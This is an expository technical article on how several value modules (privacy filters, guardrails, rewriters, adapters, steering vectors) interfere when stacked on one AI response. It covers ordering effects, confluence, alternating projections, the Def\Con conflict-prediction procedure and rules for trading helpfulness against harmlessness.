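# Interference and ordering effects when several value modules edit one AI response

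## What value modules are and the ways they can share one response

A value module is a component that checks or changes an AI model's response to serve one value or policy, such as privacy, harmlessness, honesty or tone. Companies that build products on large language models (programs that generate text one fragment at a time) often apply several value modules to the same response. The modules and their arrangement form a stack. A module that works well alone can work badly in a stack because another module has changed the text or the model it acts on.

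Suppose a user tells an assistant that they are thinking of suicide. The model drafts a sympathetic reply, and a safety module adds the email address of a crisis helpline. A privacy filter then detects the address and replaces it with a placeholder, so the user is advised to write to "[EMAIL]". Both modules worked as designed, but the user would have received the address if the privacy filter had run first.

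The case is invented, but ordinary redaction software makes this kind of mistake. *Configure Number Redaction*, a help page for Revenue.io's call-recording software, shows the redactor replacing the phone number in "Call us any time at 888-815-0802" with a placeholder, even though a business publishes such a number so that people will call it. On the same page, the redactor also removes the height of the Eiffel Tower. Newer filters take account of context. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025) describes one that distinguishes an official business address from a private person's contact details, and OpenAI has also released a context-aware filter that anyone can download. Such a filter might well leave the helpline number in place, but a builder would have to test it on the safety module's actual wording.

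### Four kinds of module

Value modules differ in what they receive, what they change and when they act.

| Module | Receives | Changes | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | The user's request, the response, or both | Nothing, or it masks or withholds text | Before generation (on the request) or after it (on the response) |
| Rewriter | The request and a finished response | The content and wording of the response | After generation |
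| Adapter | No text of its own; it attaches to the model | The model's weights | From the moment an operator activates it |
| Steering vector | The model's internal activations | Those activations | At each step of generation |

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as a function that takes the model's response y and returns the version y′ that the user receives. A typical commercial guardrail computes a risk score for y, blocks the response if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise passes it unchanged. Masking is a milder option. In the example on OpenAI's model card for its Privacy Filter, labels replace a man's name, street address and phone number in a sentence. Kuamr and colleagues also count layers that modify a response as guardrails, and much of the literature uses the term just as loosely. The difference between blocking and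 modifying matters when modules are stacked, because a rewriter is designed to send an altered version to the next module, while a component that only passes or blocks text never does.

In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) built three rewriters, for ethics, factuality and helpfulness. Each is a small language model trained on triples of a question x, a flawed response y and a corrected response y′. Training maximises log p(y′ | y, x), the log-probability of the corrected response given the question and the flawed one. A good rewriter also leaves sound text unchanged, so the prompt used to generate the training data included an example with nothing to fix, a question about the sky's colour answered "Blue". Each rewriter is paired with an "inspector", a classifier that scores the response between 0 and 1, and this score determines whether the rewriter runs.

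An adapter works inside the model. A language model consists largely of matrices of numbers, called weights, and the most common way to adapt them with little compute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*. For a weight matrix W₀ of size d × k, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A (d × r) and B (r × k), and the model uses W = W₀ + AB, with W₀ kept fixed. Because r is small, the adapter typically has less than 1% as many parameters as the base model.

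A steering vector changes a model's activations without changing its weights. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes as it generates text, and they represent the text so far. The operator picks a direction v that corresponds to a trait and adds it with a chosen strength α, so an activation h becomes h + αv. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between representing a value implicitly, spread by training across billions of parameters, and representing it explicitly in the activations. It proposes a method related to steering, in which an independent module computes a correction and feeds it to the unchanged model as extra tokens.

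One component can belong to two of these kinds, as when an adapter is used as a rewriter. Campbell and colleagues trained six adapters to correct harms such as profanity, social bias and violence. Each adapter switches on only after a special marker in the text. The base model writes a response, the marker follows, and the same model with the adapter active writes a corrected version.

### Sequence, parallel, merged

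In a sequence, each module receives the previous module's output. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, runs its guardrails in order and stops at the first denial; its privacy guardrail can also return redacted text. *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, describes a longer sequence. A detector first replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders, so that every later step complies with European privacy law, and then correction and filtering follow. If a response violates a policy, the system prompts the model to repair it and validates the result again. A helpline address added during the repair would remain unmasked unless the second validation also included the detector.

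In a parallel arrangement, every module reads the same text and a separate rule combines their findings. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's version. Its detectors run at the same time, and none receives another's results. A policy manager collects all the findings and then passes, masks or blocks the text. A policy can therefore use findings from several detectors together. For example, it may allow a person's name or mildly edgy language, yet block a sentence that combines a name with any detected hate. Detection takes only as long as the slowest detector.

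The combining rule can be cruder, such as a veto that lets any one module block the response. It can also be a score. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) combines privacy and content checks into one compliance score and uses it to choose among several candidate outputs. Running modules in parallel suits those that report findings, but two modules that rewrite the response in parallel produce different texts, which must still be reconciled.

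Builders can also merge modules before generation starts. With two adapters, the simplest merge adds both changes to the base weights, W = W₀ + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂. The model then generates a single response with no intermediate text, so any interference happens inside the weights. For that reason, *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) keeps its helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty modules outside the base model and combines them only at the time of use.

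Campbell and colleagues avoid combining modules. A router, itself an adapter, picks the single most likely harm and activates only the matching module. They acknowledge the limitation that real responses may contain many harms, and they leave using several modules on one response to future work.

### Why a module in a sequence receives unfamiliar input

A builder normally tests a module on responses straight from the model, but in a sequence only the first module is sure to receive those. Ngweta and colleagues trained three small rewriters on flawed responses from Falcon 40B, an open language model, and scored each one separately on the raw output of several models. When they ran the three in sequence, the second could receive text that the first had already rewritten. With GPT-4 as the judge, the sequence's responses still beat the raw responses of all three base models, so unfamiliar input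 does not necessarily ruin the result.

A guardrail's verdict can change even when the text it judges stays the same. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five guardrails (three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models) judge the same material twice, once alone and once with harmless Wikipedia passages attached to the user's request. Across 6,795 harmful requests, the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. When the guardrails judged responses, 8.4% of verdicts flipped even though the response was identical in both runs. The researchers labelled 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

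Stability on requests also did not predict stability on responses. The smaller GPT-oss model was the second most stable guardrail on requests and the least stable on responses. The percentages cannot be applied directly to a stack of value modules, because this experiment added context rather than an earlier module's edits, and newer guardrails may be steadier. But they give reason to doubt that a module keeps its test score wherever a builder puts it.

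Adapters have a version of the same problem. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter needs the exact saved version of the base model it was trained on, and that loading it onto any other version produces undefined behaviour. A base model that already carries a second adapter is in effect a different version.

### Interference, order dependence and conflicting objectives

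It is tempting to describe every bad combination as a conflict between modules. Three different faults fit that description, and they need different remedies.

Interference is a change in how well one module achieves its aim, caused by the presence of another. Module B interferes with module A if A scores differently on its own value when B is in the stack. Interference can occur without an ordering effect or a conflict between values. For example, adding a tone adapter to an honesty adapter can lower the honesty score, even though the adapters sum to the same result in either order and an answer could be both courteous and honest.

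Order dependence means that running the same modules in a different order produces a different final text, so B(A(y)) differs from A(B(y)). This can happen without interference. Suppose one module appends a medical disclaimer and another appends a notice that an AI wrote the text. Swapping the modules swaps the last two lines, but both notices serve their purpose in either order.

Conflicting objectives are aims that no single response can fully satisfy together, whatever order the modules run in. Suppose one guardrail flags every response that omits the customer's account number and another flags every response that includes it. Every response gets a flag, even though neither guardrail edits anything and each flags exactly what it would flag alone, in any order.

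The helpline case combines interference with order dependence. Whether it also involves conflicting objectives depends on how the company words its privacy policy. If the policy protects private people's details, a reply with the helpline's public email address satisfies both modules, and a better order or a better filter solves the problem. If the policy forbids every email address, no order can satisfy both, and someone has to decide which value takes priority.

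Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) measure interference and order effects separately in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They worked in a related setting, changing a model's weights to edit stored facts, compress the model or remove hazardous knowledge, and tested 417 combinations. One measure scores how well an intervention holds up beside another, regardless of which comes first. A second, order sensitivity, is the difference between the two orders. Compression generally weakened the factual edits, but the less damaging order depended on the compression technique. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, and compressing first worked better with AWQ.

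Interference can also be helpful. Ngweta and colleagues simulated two rewriters as simple shifts in a space of numbers. They tested three situations, in which applying one rewriter left the other value's score unchanged, raised it or lowered it. When each rewriter lowered the other value's score, the simulated sequence failed to bring both scores above the target within five steps. Such a failure could mean that no response can meet both targets, or that one can but the two rewriters are too blunt to reach it.

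### Why builders use separate modules at all

Despite these hazards, there is a mostly organisational case for using separate modules instead of a single model trained on every value at once. Different people own different values, and their rules change at different times and places. DeLuca and colleagues separate detection from action so that the same detectors can be used under European and Californian privacy law by changing only the policy template. Campbell and colleagues make a similar point about harm, since what counts as a risk varies with culture, regulation and politics. Their design also lets a company add an adapter it trained on its proprietary data.

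Separate modules also spare builders from retraining the main model. Ngweta and colleagues complain that conventional alignment must be repeated for every new model and every new criterion, whereas one rewriter can work with any model. In Campbell and colleagues' design, adding or removing a harm requires only minor retraining of the router. *MAPES* (2026) trains one adapter per value and lets each training example update only the adapter for its assigned value, which keeps the values from interfering with one another during training. They may still interfere once a builder combines the adapters.

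Auditability is the more debatable advantage. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) argues that confining changes to well-defined parts, which builders can reuse or replace, makes it clearer which part is responsible for which behaviour. That holds only if someone keeps records. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse after a document index, a guardrail and a system prompt all change within the same two weeks. Nothing crashes and the dashboards show no problems, so the team cannot trace the cause without a log of which versions produced each response. Modules that can be updated without retraining therefore still need retesting. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, add that filters increase latency and memory use, and that when the data drift, both the main model and its filters may need retraining.

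A jointly trained model has no handovers between modules and no order of application, and its training can weigh one value against another on the same example. But its owner has to retrain it when a policy changes, and cannot easily remove one value or point to the part that enforces it. There is little evidence directly comparing joint training with separate modules. Campbell and colleagues trained their router and adapters both separately and jointly, and found that the router picked the right harm about equally well either way. However, their system handles one harm per response, so the result is weak evidence about values that must share one. Some products fall between these designs. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) covers safety moderation and personal data with a single family of compact classifiers, but its deployed pipeline still relies mainly on fixed rules for some categories of personal data.

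## Predicting whether two modules will interfere

Five modules can run in 120 orders, so a builder will want to rule out as much interference as possible before testing. Much of it can be predicted from what each module reads, what it changes and what it needs other modules to leave intact. Two mathematical properties, commutation and idempotence, make these predictions more exact.

### Commuting and idempotent modules

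Two modules A and B commute if, for every response y, running A then B gives the same text as running B then A. A module is idempotent if a second run changes nothing, so A(A(y)) = A(y). A filter that deletes email addresses is idempotent because the first run leaves none to delete. A module that appends a disclaimer is idempotent only if it first checks whether the disclaimer is already there. Idempotence matters because deployed systems often run a module twice, for instance when they repair a response and validate it again.

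Interference is easy to predict among guardrails that only pass or block text. If several of them read the same fixed text and the response goes out only if all of them pass it, their order cannot change the verdict. If the system stops at the first denial, though, the order determines which reason it logs and which refusal message the user sees. The verdict can vary if a guardrail also reads the findings of earlier ones or samples its answer at random. How often the guardrails together wrongly block a response is a separate problem.

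Edits generally do not commute. If a filter masks an email address before a guardrail checks for personal data, the response passes, but if the guardrail runs first, it blocks the response. Two edits do commute if they change separate passages and neither module bases its decision on text that the other changes. Suppose a tone module rewrites the opening sentence of any response that contains an exclamation mark, and a punctuation module turns exclamation marks into full stops. Even if the two never change the same words, the tone module does nothing when the punctuation module runs first.

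### A worked example with three modules

Consider a stack of three simple modules:

- P deletes every email address.
- L cuts text from the end until 40 words remain.
- D appends a 12-word disclaimer: "This is not medical advice. For help, write to our helpline:" followed by the helpline's email address.

The model's draft has 38 words, one of which is a private person's email address. The product requires a response that omits the address, has at most 40 words, and includes the complete disclaimer. The table covers all six orders.

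| Order | Words after each step | What remains of the disclaimer | Requirement missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, L, D | 37, 37, 49 | All of it | Length |
| L, P, D | 38, 37, 49 | All of it | Length |
| P, D, L | 37, 49, 40 | "This is not" | Disclaimer |
| D, P, L | 50, 48, 40 | "This is not" | Disclaimer |
| D, L, P | 50, 40, 39 | "This is" | Disclaimer |
| L, D, P | 38, 50, 48 | Everything except the address | Length and disclaimer |

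Every order removes the private address, but none meets all three requirements. As in the earlier helpline case, P damages the disclaimer whenever it runs after D. L and D also fail together in either order, because L leaves no room for the disclaimer if it runs first and cuts the disclaimer off if it runs second. Changing P to keep the helpline's address would therefore not have fixed the stack.

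Making L cut to 28 words fixes this by leaving 12 for the disclaimer. The response is then 37 words long after P, 28 after L and 40 after D, so it meets all three requirements but loses nine words of the answer. The problem was L's setting rather than a conflict between the objectives, because L's builder gave it the whole product's limit without allowing for text added afterwards.

The example also shows that a builder who ran a quick test on only short drafts would wrongly conclude that the order of P and L never matters. P and L commute on this draft because it is already under 40 words. On a 45-word draft with an address near the beginning, P then L gives 40 words, while L then P gives 39.

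Running a stack again on its own output can change the text. On a second run of the original stack P, L, D, P strips the helpline's address, L cuts the disclaimer down to "This is not", and D adds a complete disclaimer after the fragment, which brings the result to 52 words. The repaired stack gives exactly the same text on a second run, even though D alone is not idempotent, because the cut to 28 words removes the old disclaimer before D adds a new one. Whether a retry is safe therefore depends on the whole stack, and a builder cannot determine it by checking each module separately.

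### Confluence in rewriting systems

Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem in rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another. In arithmetic, for example, (3 + 4) × (1 + 1) comes to 14 whichever bracket one works out first. A system is confluent if any two expressions reached from the same starting expression can be brought to a common one by further steps.

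*A Modular Lean 4 Framework for Confluence and Strong Normalization* (2025) contains computer-checked proofs of the main tools for establishing this, including Newman's lemma and the Hindley-Rosen lemma. By Newman's lemma, if the rules always stop eventually, it is enough to check the forks that arise from a single step. By the Hindley-Rosen lemma, if two sets of rules are each confluent and commute with each other, their combination is confluent too. A builder can therefore check each new module against the existing ones without starting again. For modules that work by fixed patterns, the forks to examine are the places where two patterns can touch the same text, such as the helpline's address in the worked example.

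Coming to a stop is another matter. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) sets the reader the exercise of finding two systems that commute and always stop on their own, but can run for ever together. Text offers an easy solution. One module changes "can't" to "cannot" for formality, and another changes "cannot" to "can't" for brevity. Each finishes after one pass, but a system that runs both until neither has anything to change will never finish. (They commute only in the looser sense used for rewriting systems, in which further steps must be able to reunite the two results.)

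P and D could also loop forever. Suppose D appended its disclaimer whenever it found no complete one, and the system repeated P and D until the text stopped changing. P would strip the address from the disclaimer, D would append another disclaimer, and the response would grow by 11 words each round.

Confluence guarantees the same final text in any order only when the rules run until none applies. Most stacks run each module once, and after a single pass even confluent rules can produce different texts depending on their order. No one can list the rules inside a language model that rewrites text, so for such modules builders can use the theory to decide what questions to ask, but not to prove anything.

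### A geometric picture

We can picture each possible response as a point on a plane. A response satisfies value A if it lies on the line y = 0, and value B if it lies on the line y = x. Each module projects the response onto its value's line, meaning it moves the response to the nearest point on that line.

Suppose the response starts at the point (2, 1). If module A runs first, it moves the response to (2, 0), and module B then moves it to (1, 1). If B runs first, it moves the response to (1.5, 1.5), and A then moves it to (1.5, 0). In both cases the response ends on the line of the module that ran last and off the other line, even though both modules are idempotent.

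If the modules alternate, starting with A, the response moves to (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and so on, approaching (0, 0), where both values hold. *The Method of Alternating Projections* (Ginat, 2018) introduces the subject with the same two lines. John von Neumann published the general result in 1949 for lines and planes through the origin and their counterparts in higher dimensions. Alternating between any two of them always leads toward the shared point nearest the start.

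The speed depends on the angle θ between the lines. Each full round multiplies the remaining distance by cos²θ, which follows from a theorem in *Characterizing Arbitrarily Slow Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections* (Bauschke, Deutsch and Hundal, 2007). At 45 degrees, as here, every round halves the distance. At 10 degrees, a round removes only about 3% of it, so halving it takes about 23 rounds.

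When the lines are perpendicular, one round is enough and the order doesn't matter. For example, projecting (2, 1) onto the lines y = 0 and x = 0, in either order, gives (0, 0). Bauschke and colleagues state the general rule that two projections commute exactly when applying one after the other gives the nearest point where both values hold.

Parallel lines have no common point, so if A holds on y = 0 and B on y = 1, the response moves between (2, 0) and (2, 1) forever. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) reviews six decades of work on such cases. With two sets that do not meet, alternation can at best settle into a cycle between their nearest points, and with more sets the cycle can pass through each in turn. Smaller steps narrow the cycle. If each module moves the response only halfway to its line, the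 response ends up alternating between y = 1/3 and y = 2/3. As the steps shrink towards zero, the cycle closes on y = 1/2, a compromise that satisfies neither value.

Censor and Zaknoon point out that people also use these methods when they do not know whether a common solution exists. A builder who alternates two rewriters is in the same position. If the text settles, the values were probably compatible. If it keeps changing, that is weaker evidence of a conflict, because lines that cross at a small angle look almost parallel for many rounds. Even when the values are compatible, the only answer that both rewriters leave unchanged may have lost much of what the model first wrote, just as the point (0, 0) is more than twice as far from the original response as (1, 1), where a single pass of A then B ended.

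Unlike projections, real rewriters do not look for the nearest acceptable text, and they may not be idempotent, so a second pass may change the text again. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The text fell into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means exact repetition, English sentences scored 0.60 with Llama 3 70B, 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B. Alternating between four models, or among four prompts, did not break the cycle.

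The text was expected to keep changing under a paraphrasing prompt, which demands new wording every time. The cycle also appeared when the task was to polish a paragraph (0.86) or make it more formal (0.65), and these results are more relevant because those tasks are closer to what a tone module does. These experiments had no second value to reverse the edits, so a cycle between two rewriters does not prove that their aims conflict. A system that repeats a rewriter until nothing changes also needs a limit on the number of rounds.

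### Def\Con and the causes of conflict

Geometry describes what happens when modules interfere, but it does not predict which ones will. The most developed prediction rule comes from machine-learning security, where a defence is a measure that protects a model against one risk. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, found that several pairs of defences conflict, and that relaxing their settings did not let both defences work well together. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, used the reasons for such conflicts to develop a prediction procedure called Def\Con.

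They identify two causes. In the first, a later defence removes something that an earlier one relies on. For example, an owner can watermark a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer and so proves where the model came from. Training the model to resist manipulated inputs tends to suppress backdoors, including the watermark. In the second, a later defence overrides the earlier one's changes, as when further training on one goal makes a model forget what it learned for another.

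Given an earlier and a later defence, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Does the later defence make global changes, meaning changes to the model itself or to every training record? If so, predict a conflict. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all, predict that the two are compatible.
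3. Does the earlier defence make use of a risk, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, predict that the two are compatible. If so, go to step 4.
4. Does the later defence protect against that risk, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that the two are compatible.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a naive rule that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages and conflict otherwise. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, so always predicting "compatible" would score 50%. On eight pairs from earlier research, Def\Con scored 90% and the naive rule 40%. On 30 new pairs, the scores were 81% and 36%, and Def\Con's rose to 86% after the researchers adjusted the defences' settings and one of the conflicts disappeared. All the new tests used small image classifiers, which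 sorted pictures of clothing by type or faces by age.

The naive rule missed every real conflict because all of them were between defences at different stages. Putting two defences in separate parts of the pipeline did not prevent them from conflicting. The sample somewhat exaggerates this result because it excludes ten pairs in which both defences act during training.

That omission also means the tests provide little evidence about the second cause, since none of the 38 pairs reached the branch of step 2 that predicts a conflict. The eight known pairs are weak evidence too, because the researchers had refined the procedure on earlier research, and one verdict depends on a doubtful classification. That verdict concerns two techniques that alter training data, one for fairness and one for privacy. The researchers classed the changes made by both techniques as local and correctly predicted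 that the pair was compatible. Elsewhere in the paper they class both techniques as global, which would have made the prediction wrong and the score 80%.

Def\Con's three errors on the new pairs were all conflicts it failed to predict. In two of them, the later defence was damaged. In one case, fairness training ruined a technique for recognising stolen models, probably because it had shifted the boundary between categories that the technique relies on. Def\Con has no step for detecting damage to the later defence, because both causes of conflict it checks for concern damage to the earlier one.

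### Evidence from language models

*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the override rule. The researchers took six defences that change a language model's weights, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, and applied them in pairs to six models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. This gave 144 ordered combinations. If changing the whole model always overrode earlier work, nearly all of these should have been conflicts. Only 57 were, even though the researchers counted any loss of the earlier protection as a conflict, as long as the later defence achieved its own aim. In many other cases the later defence strengthened the earlier protection. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, but the override rule looks too pessimistic for language models.

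The two values involved did not determine the outcome either. On the smallest Llama model, a privacy technique that removes specific knowledge undid 31% of an earlier safety gain, while the same two techniques in the other order did no harm. Another privacy technique undid 70% of the safety gain on a small Gemma model but made a larger Gemma model even safer. However, a form of safety training that exposes the model to deliberately disturbed inputs undid between 19% and 72% of an earlier fairness gain in all 12 cases.

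A single defence can also harm a value it was not meant to affect. *Amulet* (2025) describes a software library for measuring these side effects, which it distinguishes from clashes between defences, and notes that the factors behind them have not yet been comprehensively evaluated. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) looked for such side effects in 32 defended language models. Of 166 checks on risks that a defence did not target, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. Direct questions sometimes missed damage that attempts to extract private data revealed, so an easy test can make a defence look harmless.

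### What carries over to text modules

These experiments changed models' weights or training data, not finished text, so their percentages do not apply to rewriters, but the two causes have clear counterparts. A brevity rewriter that deletes phrases such as "I am not certain" removes what an honesty module relies on. A rewriter that rephrases the whole response can override a careful edit to one clause. Running modules that rewrite freely before modules that make small, exact edits is therefore a sensible default.

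However, a builder should not follow Def\Con's steps literally. Rewriters and output filters all act after the model has generated its response, so they count as a single stage. For D followed by P, step 2 would predict no conflict, because P changes only a word here and there. But one of those words is the helpline's address. Steps 3 and 4 would catch the problem, since D relies on showing an address and P removes addresses, but the procedure reserves those steps for defences at different stages. With text modules, a builder should check what each module relies on for every pair. The errors described above suggest checking in both directions, because an earlier module can also spoil the input that a later one needs.

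Checking modules in pairs can also miss interference. Duddu and colleagues extend their procedure to three or more defences by checking two at a time, and they argue that these checks are sufficient. Shared limits are a counterexample when modules edit text. Suppose the 38-word draft has a limit of 55 words, and two modules each append a 12-word notice. The response fits the limit with either notice alone, at 50 words, but exceeds it with both, at 62.

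Interference is easier to test directly in text modules. Def\Con is meant to spare people training runs that take a lot of compute, whereas running two text modules in both orders on a few hundred drafts takes little. Prediction is then mainly useful for choosing the drafts most likely to expose a fault, such as a long draft with an address near the beginning.

### Questions to ask of any pair

- Can a person write one response by hand that satisfies both modules? If not, the objectives conflict and no order will help.
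- Does either module add anything that the other deletes, masks or blocks?
- Does the later module rewrite the whole response? If so, which of the earlier module's words must survive, and what will check that they do?
- Does the earlier module change anything that the later one reads when deciding whether to act?
- Do the modules share a limit, such as length, and has each left room for what comes after it?
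- Does running either module twice, or the pair twice, change the text again?
- What does each module do to values it was not built to serve?
- Which drafts would come out differently in the two orders, and would either version break a requirement?

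## Deciding which value wins when they conflict

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a security flaw in a popular router. A helpfulness rewriter adds the exact steps that trigger the flaw, and a harmlessness rewriter deletes them. The user gets the steps only if the helpfulness rewriter runs last, so no order can satisfy both values.

When values truly conflict, changing the order of the modules only changes which value is sacrificed. A builder who chooses an order for technical reasons, such as speed, also sets a priority between the values, perhaps without noticing. Giving each value a veto sets a priority too, because a veto leaves the user with no answer, which sacrifices helpfulness.

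Many conflicts are matters of degree, since a response can be more or less helpful and more or less harmful. The builder then needs a rule for trading one value against another.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The best-known list of values for an assistant comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The Anthropic researchers called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and expected the best behaviour to involve a compromise between the three.

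Askell and colleagues also asked whether helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are really separate values. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding something that is in their interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same thing. Honesty follows from these two if people value honesty, because an assistant that served people's values would then be honest. Helpfulness and harmlessness do not follow from honesty, however. Askell and colleagues kept all three values for practical reasons, such as that active harm is easier to recognise when it is treated separately from a withheld benefit.

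If the reduction holds, conflicts that involve only one person are superficial. An honest answer may hurt someone's feelings, but that person's overall interest determines whether to give it. Conflicts between people remain, because no assistant can serve everyone when one person wants help building a bomb to use against others.

The reduction doesn't help much in building a stack of value modules, because an honesty module and a harmlessness module score the same text separately, and neither estimates what would be best for the user overall. Even a superficial conflict therefore needs a rule for combining the scores. Honesty can also conflict with itself, as Askell and colleagues note in passing, because a true statement can still leave the listener with a false belief.

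A builder could train one scorer on the combined criterion. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, did this with reward models, which are trained to score responses as people would. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than those trained on one alone. Neurons that promoted one value often suppressed the other, although the two values also shared many neurons. These results are a reason to keep the scores separate and combine them by a stated rule.

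### Four rules and what they choose

Let h(y) be the helpfulness score of a response y, and s(y) its harmlessness score, both out of 10. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the system has four candidate responses:

- A gives exact figures for an overdose. It scores (9, 4), with helpfulness first.
- B gives the maximum safe dose and the warning signs of an overdose. It scores (7, 7).
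- C gives general advice and the number of a poison helpline. It scores (5, 8).
- D declines and suggests asking a pharmacist. It scores (3, 9).

The scores are invented. The table applies four common rules to them.

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w·h(y) + (1 − w)·s(y) | B if w = 0.5; A if w = 0.7 |
| Floor | Maximise h(y) among responses with s(y) ≥ f | C if f = 8 |
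| Strict priority | Maximise s(y), and use h(y) only to break ties | D |
| Pareto front | Keep y unless some y′ is at least as good on both scores and better on one | A, B, C and D |

With equal weights, B wins with an average of 7, ahead of A and C at 6.5 and D at 6. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, A rises to 7.5 and B stays at 7. A overtakes B when helpfulness has more than 60% of the weight.

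C never wins a weighted sum outright. When w is one third, B, C and D all score 7, and at any other weight at least one candidate beats C. If C's harmlessness fell to 7.9, no weight would select it, even though it would still be on the Pareto front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states the general result that maximising a sum with positive weights always gives a point on the front, but only a "supported" one, meaning a point that some set of weights can reach. A builder who wants a response like C may therefore never find it by adjusting the weights.

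The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the helpfulness scorer used a 20-point scale, so that all its scores doubled, an equally weighted sum would pick A instead of B. The strict-priority choice and the Pareto front would not change.

A floor is easier to explain to the policy's owner, but raising it by one point can change which candidate wins. A floor of 7 picks B, 8 picks C and 9 picks D. No candidate meets a floor of 10, so the builder needs a fallback, such as a refusal or another attempt. Strict priority is more extreme because it would give up any amount of helpfulness for the smallest gain in harmlessness.

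The Pareto front only eliminates bad options. If the system produced a fifth candidate scoring (4, 6), the rule would discard it because B is better on both values. A person or another rule must choose among the remaining candidates.

If weights are hard to justify, a builder could also maximise the lower of the two scores, which picks B here. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes this kind of max-min rule, partly because weights tuned on one set of requests may not suit later ones.

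### Filters that contain a priority

Product teams often choose among candidates by filtering them in stages, and the order of the filters can act as a priority rule. If a system first keeps the two most harmless candidates, C and D, and then picks the more helpful of them, it returns C. If it first keeps the two most helpful, A and B, and then picks the more harmless of them, it returns B. The two versions give the user different advice, even though neither contains a weight or a floor that a reviewer could question.

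The order matters here because each filter ranks the candidates it receives. Filters with fixed thresholds give the same result in either order. For example, requiring a harmlessness score of at least 7 and a helpfulness score of at least 5 leaves B and C, although the system must still choose between them.

Another weakness of ranking filters is that a candidate nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the model produces a fifth candidate, a bare refusal that scores (1, 10). The two most harmless candidates are now D and the bare refusal, so the system returns D instead of C. With a floor of 8, the system would still return C.

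### Training with a cost limit

A developer can also build these rules into the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the floor rule to this process. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the two sets of judgements train a reward model r and a cost model c, which measures harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the training problem as

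maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is the request, E is the average over requests and responses, and d is the limit on harm. In practice the algorithm maximises the average of r − λ(c − d), adjusting λ as training proceeds so that harm costs more when the model exceeds the limit.

The multiplier λ links the floor to the weighted sum by setting how many points of helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth. In the painkiller example, a floor of 8 corresponds to λ = 2, which makes h + 2s equal to 21 for B, C and D.

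The limit applies to average harmlessness, so it is weaker than a minimum for every response. If the average had to be at least 5.5, a model could give A half the time and B half the time, even though A scores only 4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

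*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without retraining the model. The method estimates λ from a small set of requests. Because average harm never rises as λ increases, a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. The system then samples several responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

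The tests used two models with about three billion parameters each. On the Llama model, the search set the penalty for harm at 0.6. With no penalty, the selected responses were highly harmful, while raising it to 2.0 made them less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of the methods tested, so the lower-compute approach didn't fully replace training.

These results came from reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing the penalty for harm made little difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the scores that did change came from the same kind of model that selected the responses, so it is unclear how much difference a human reader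 would notice.

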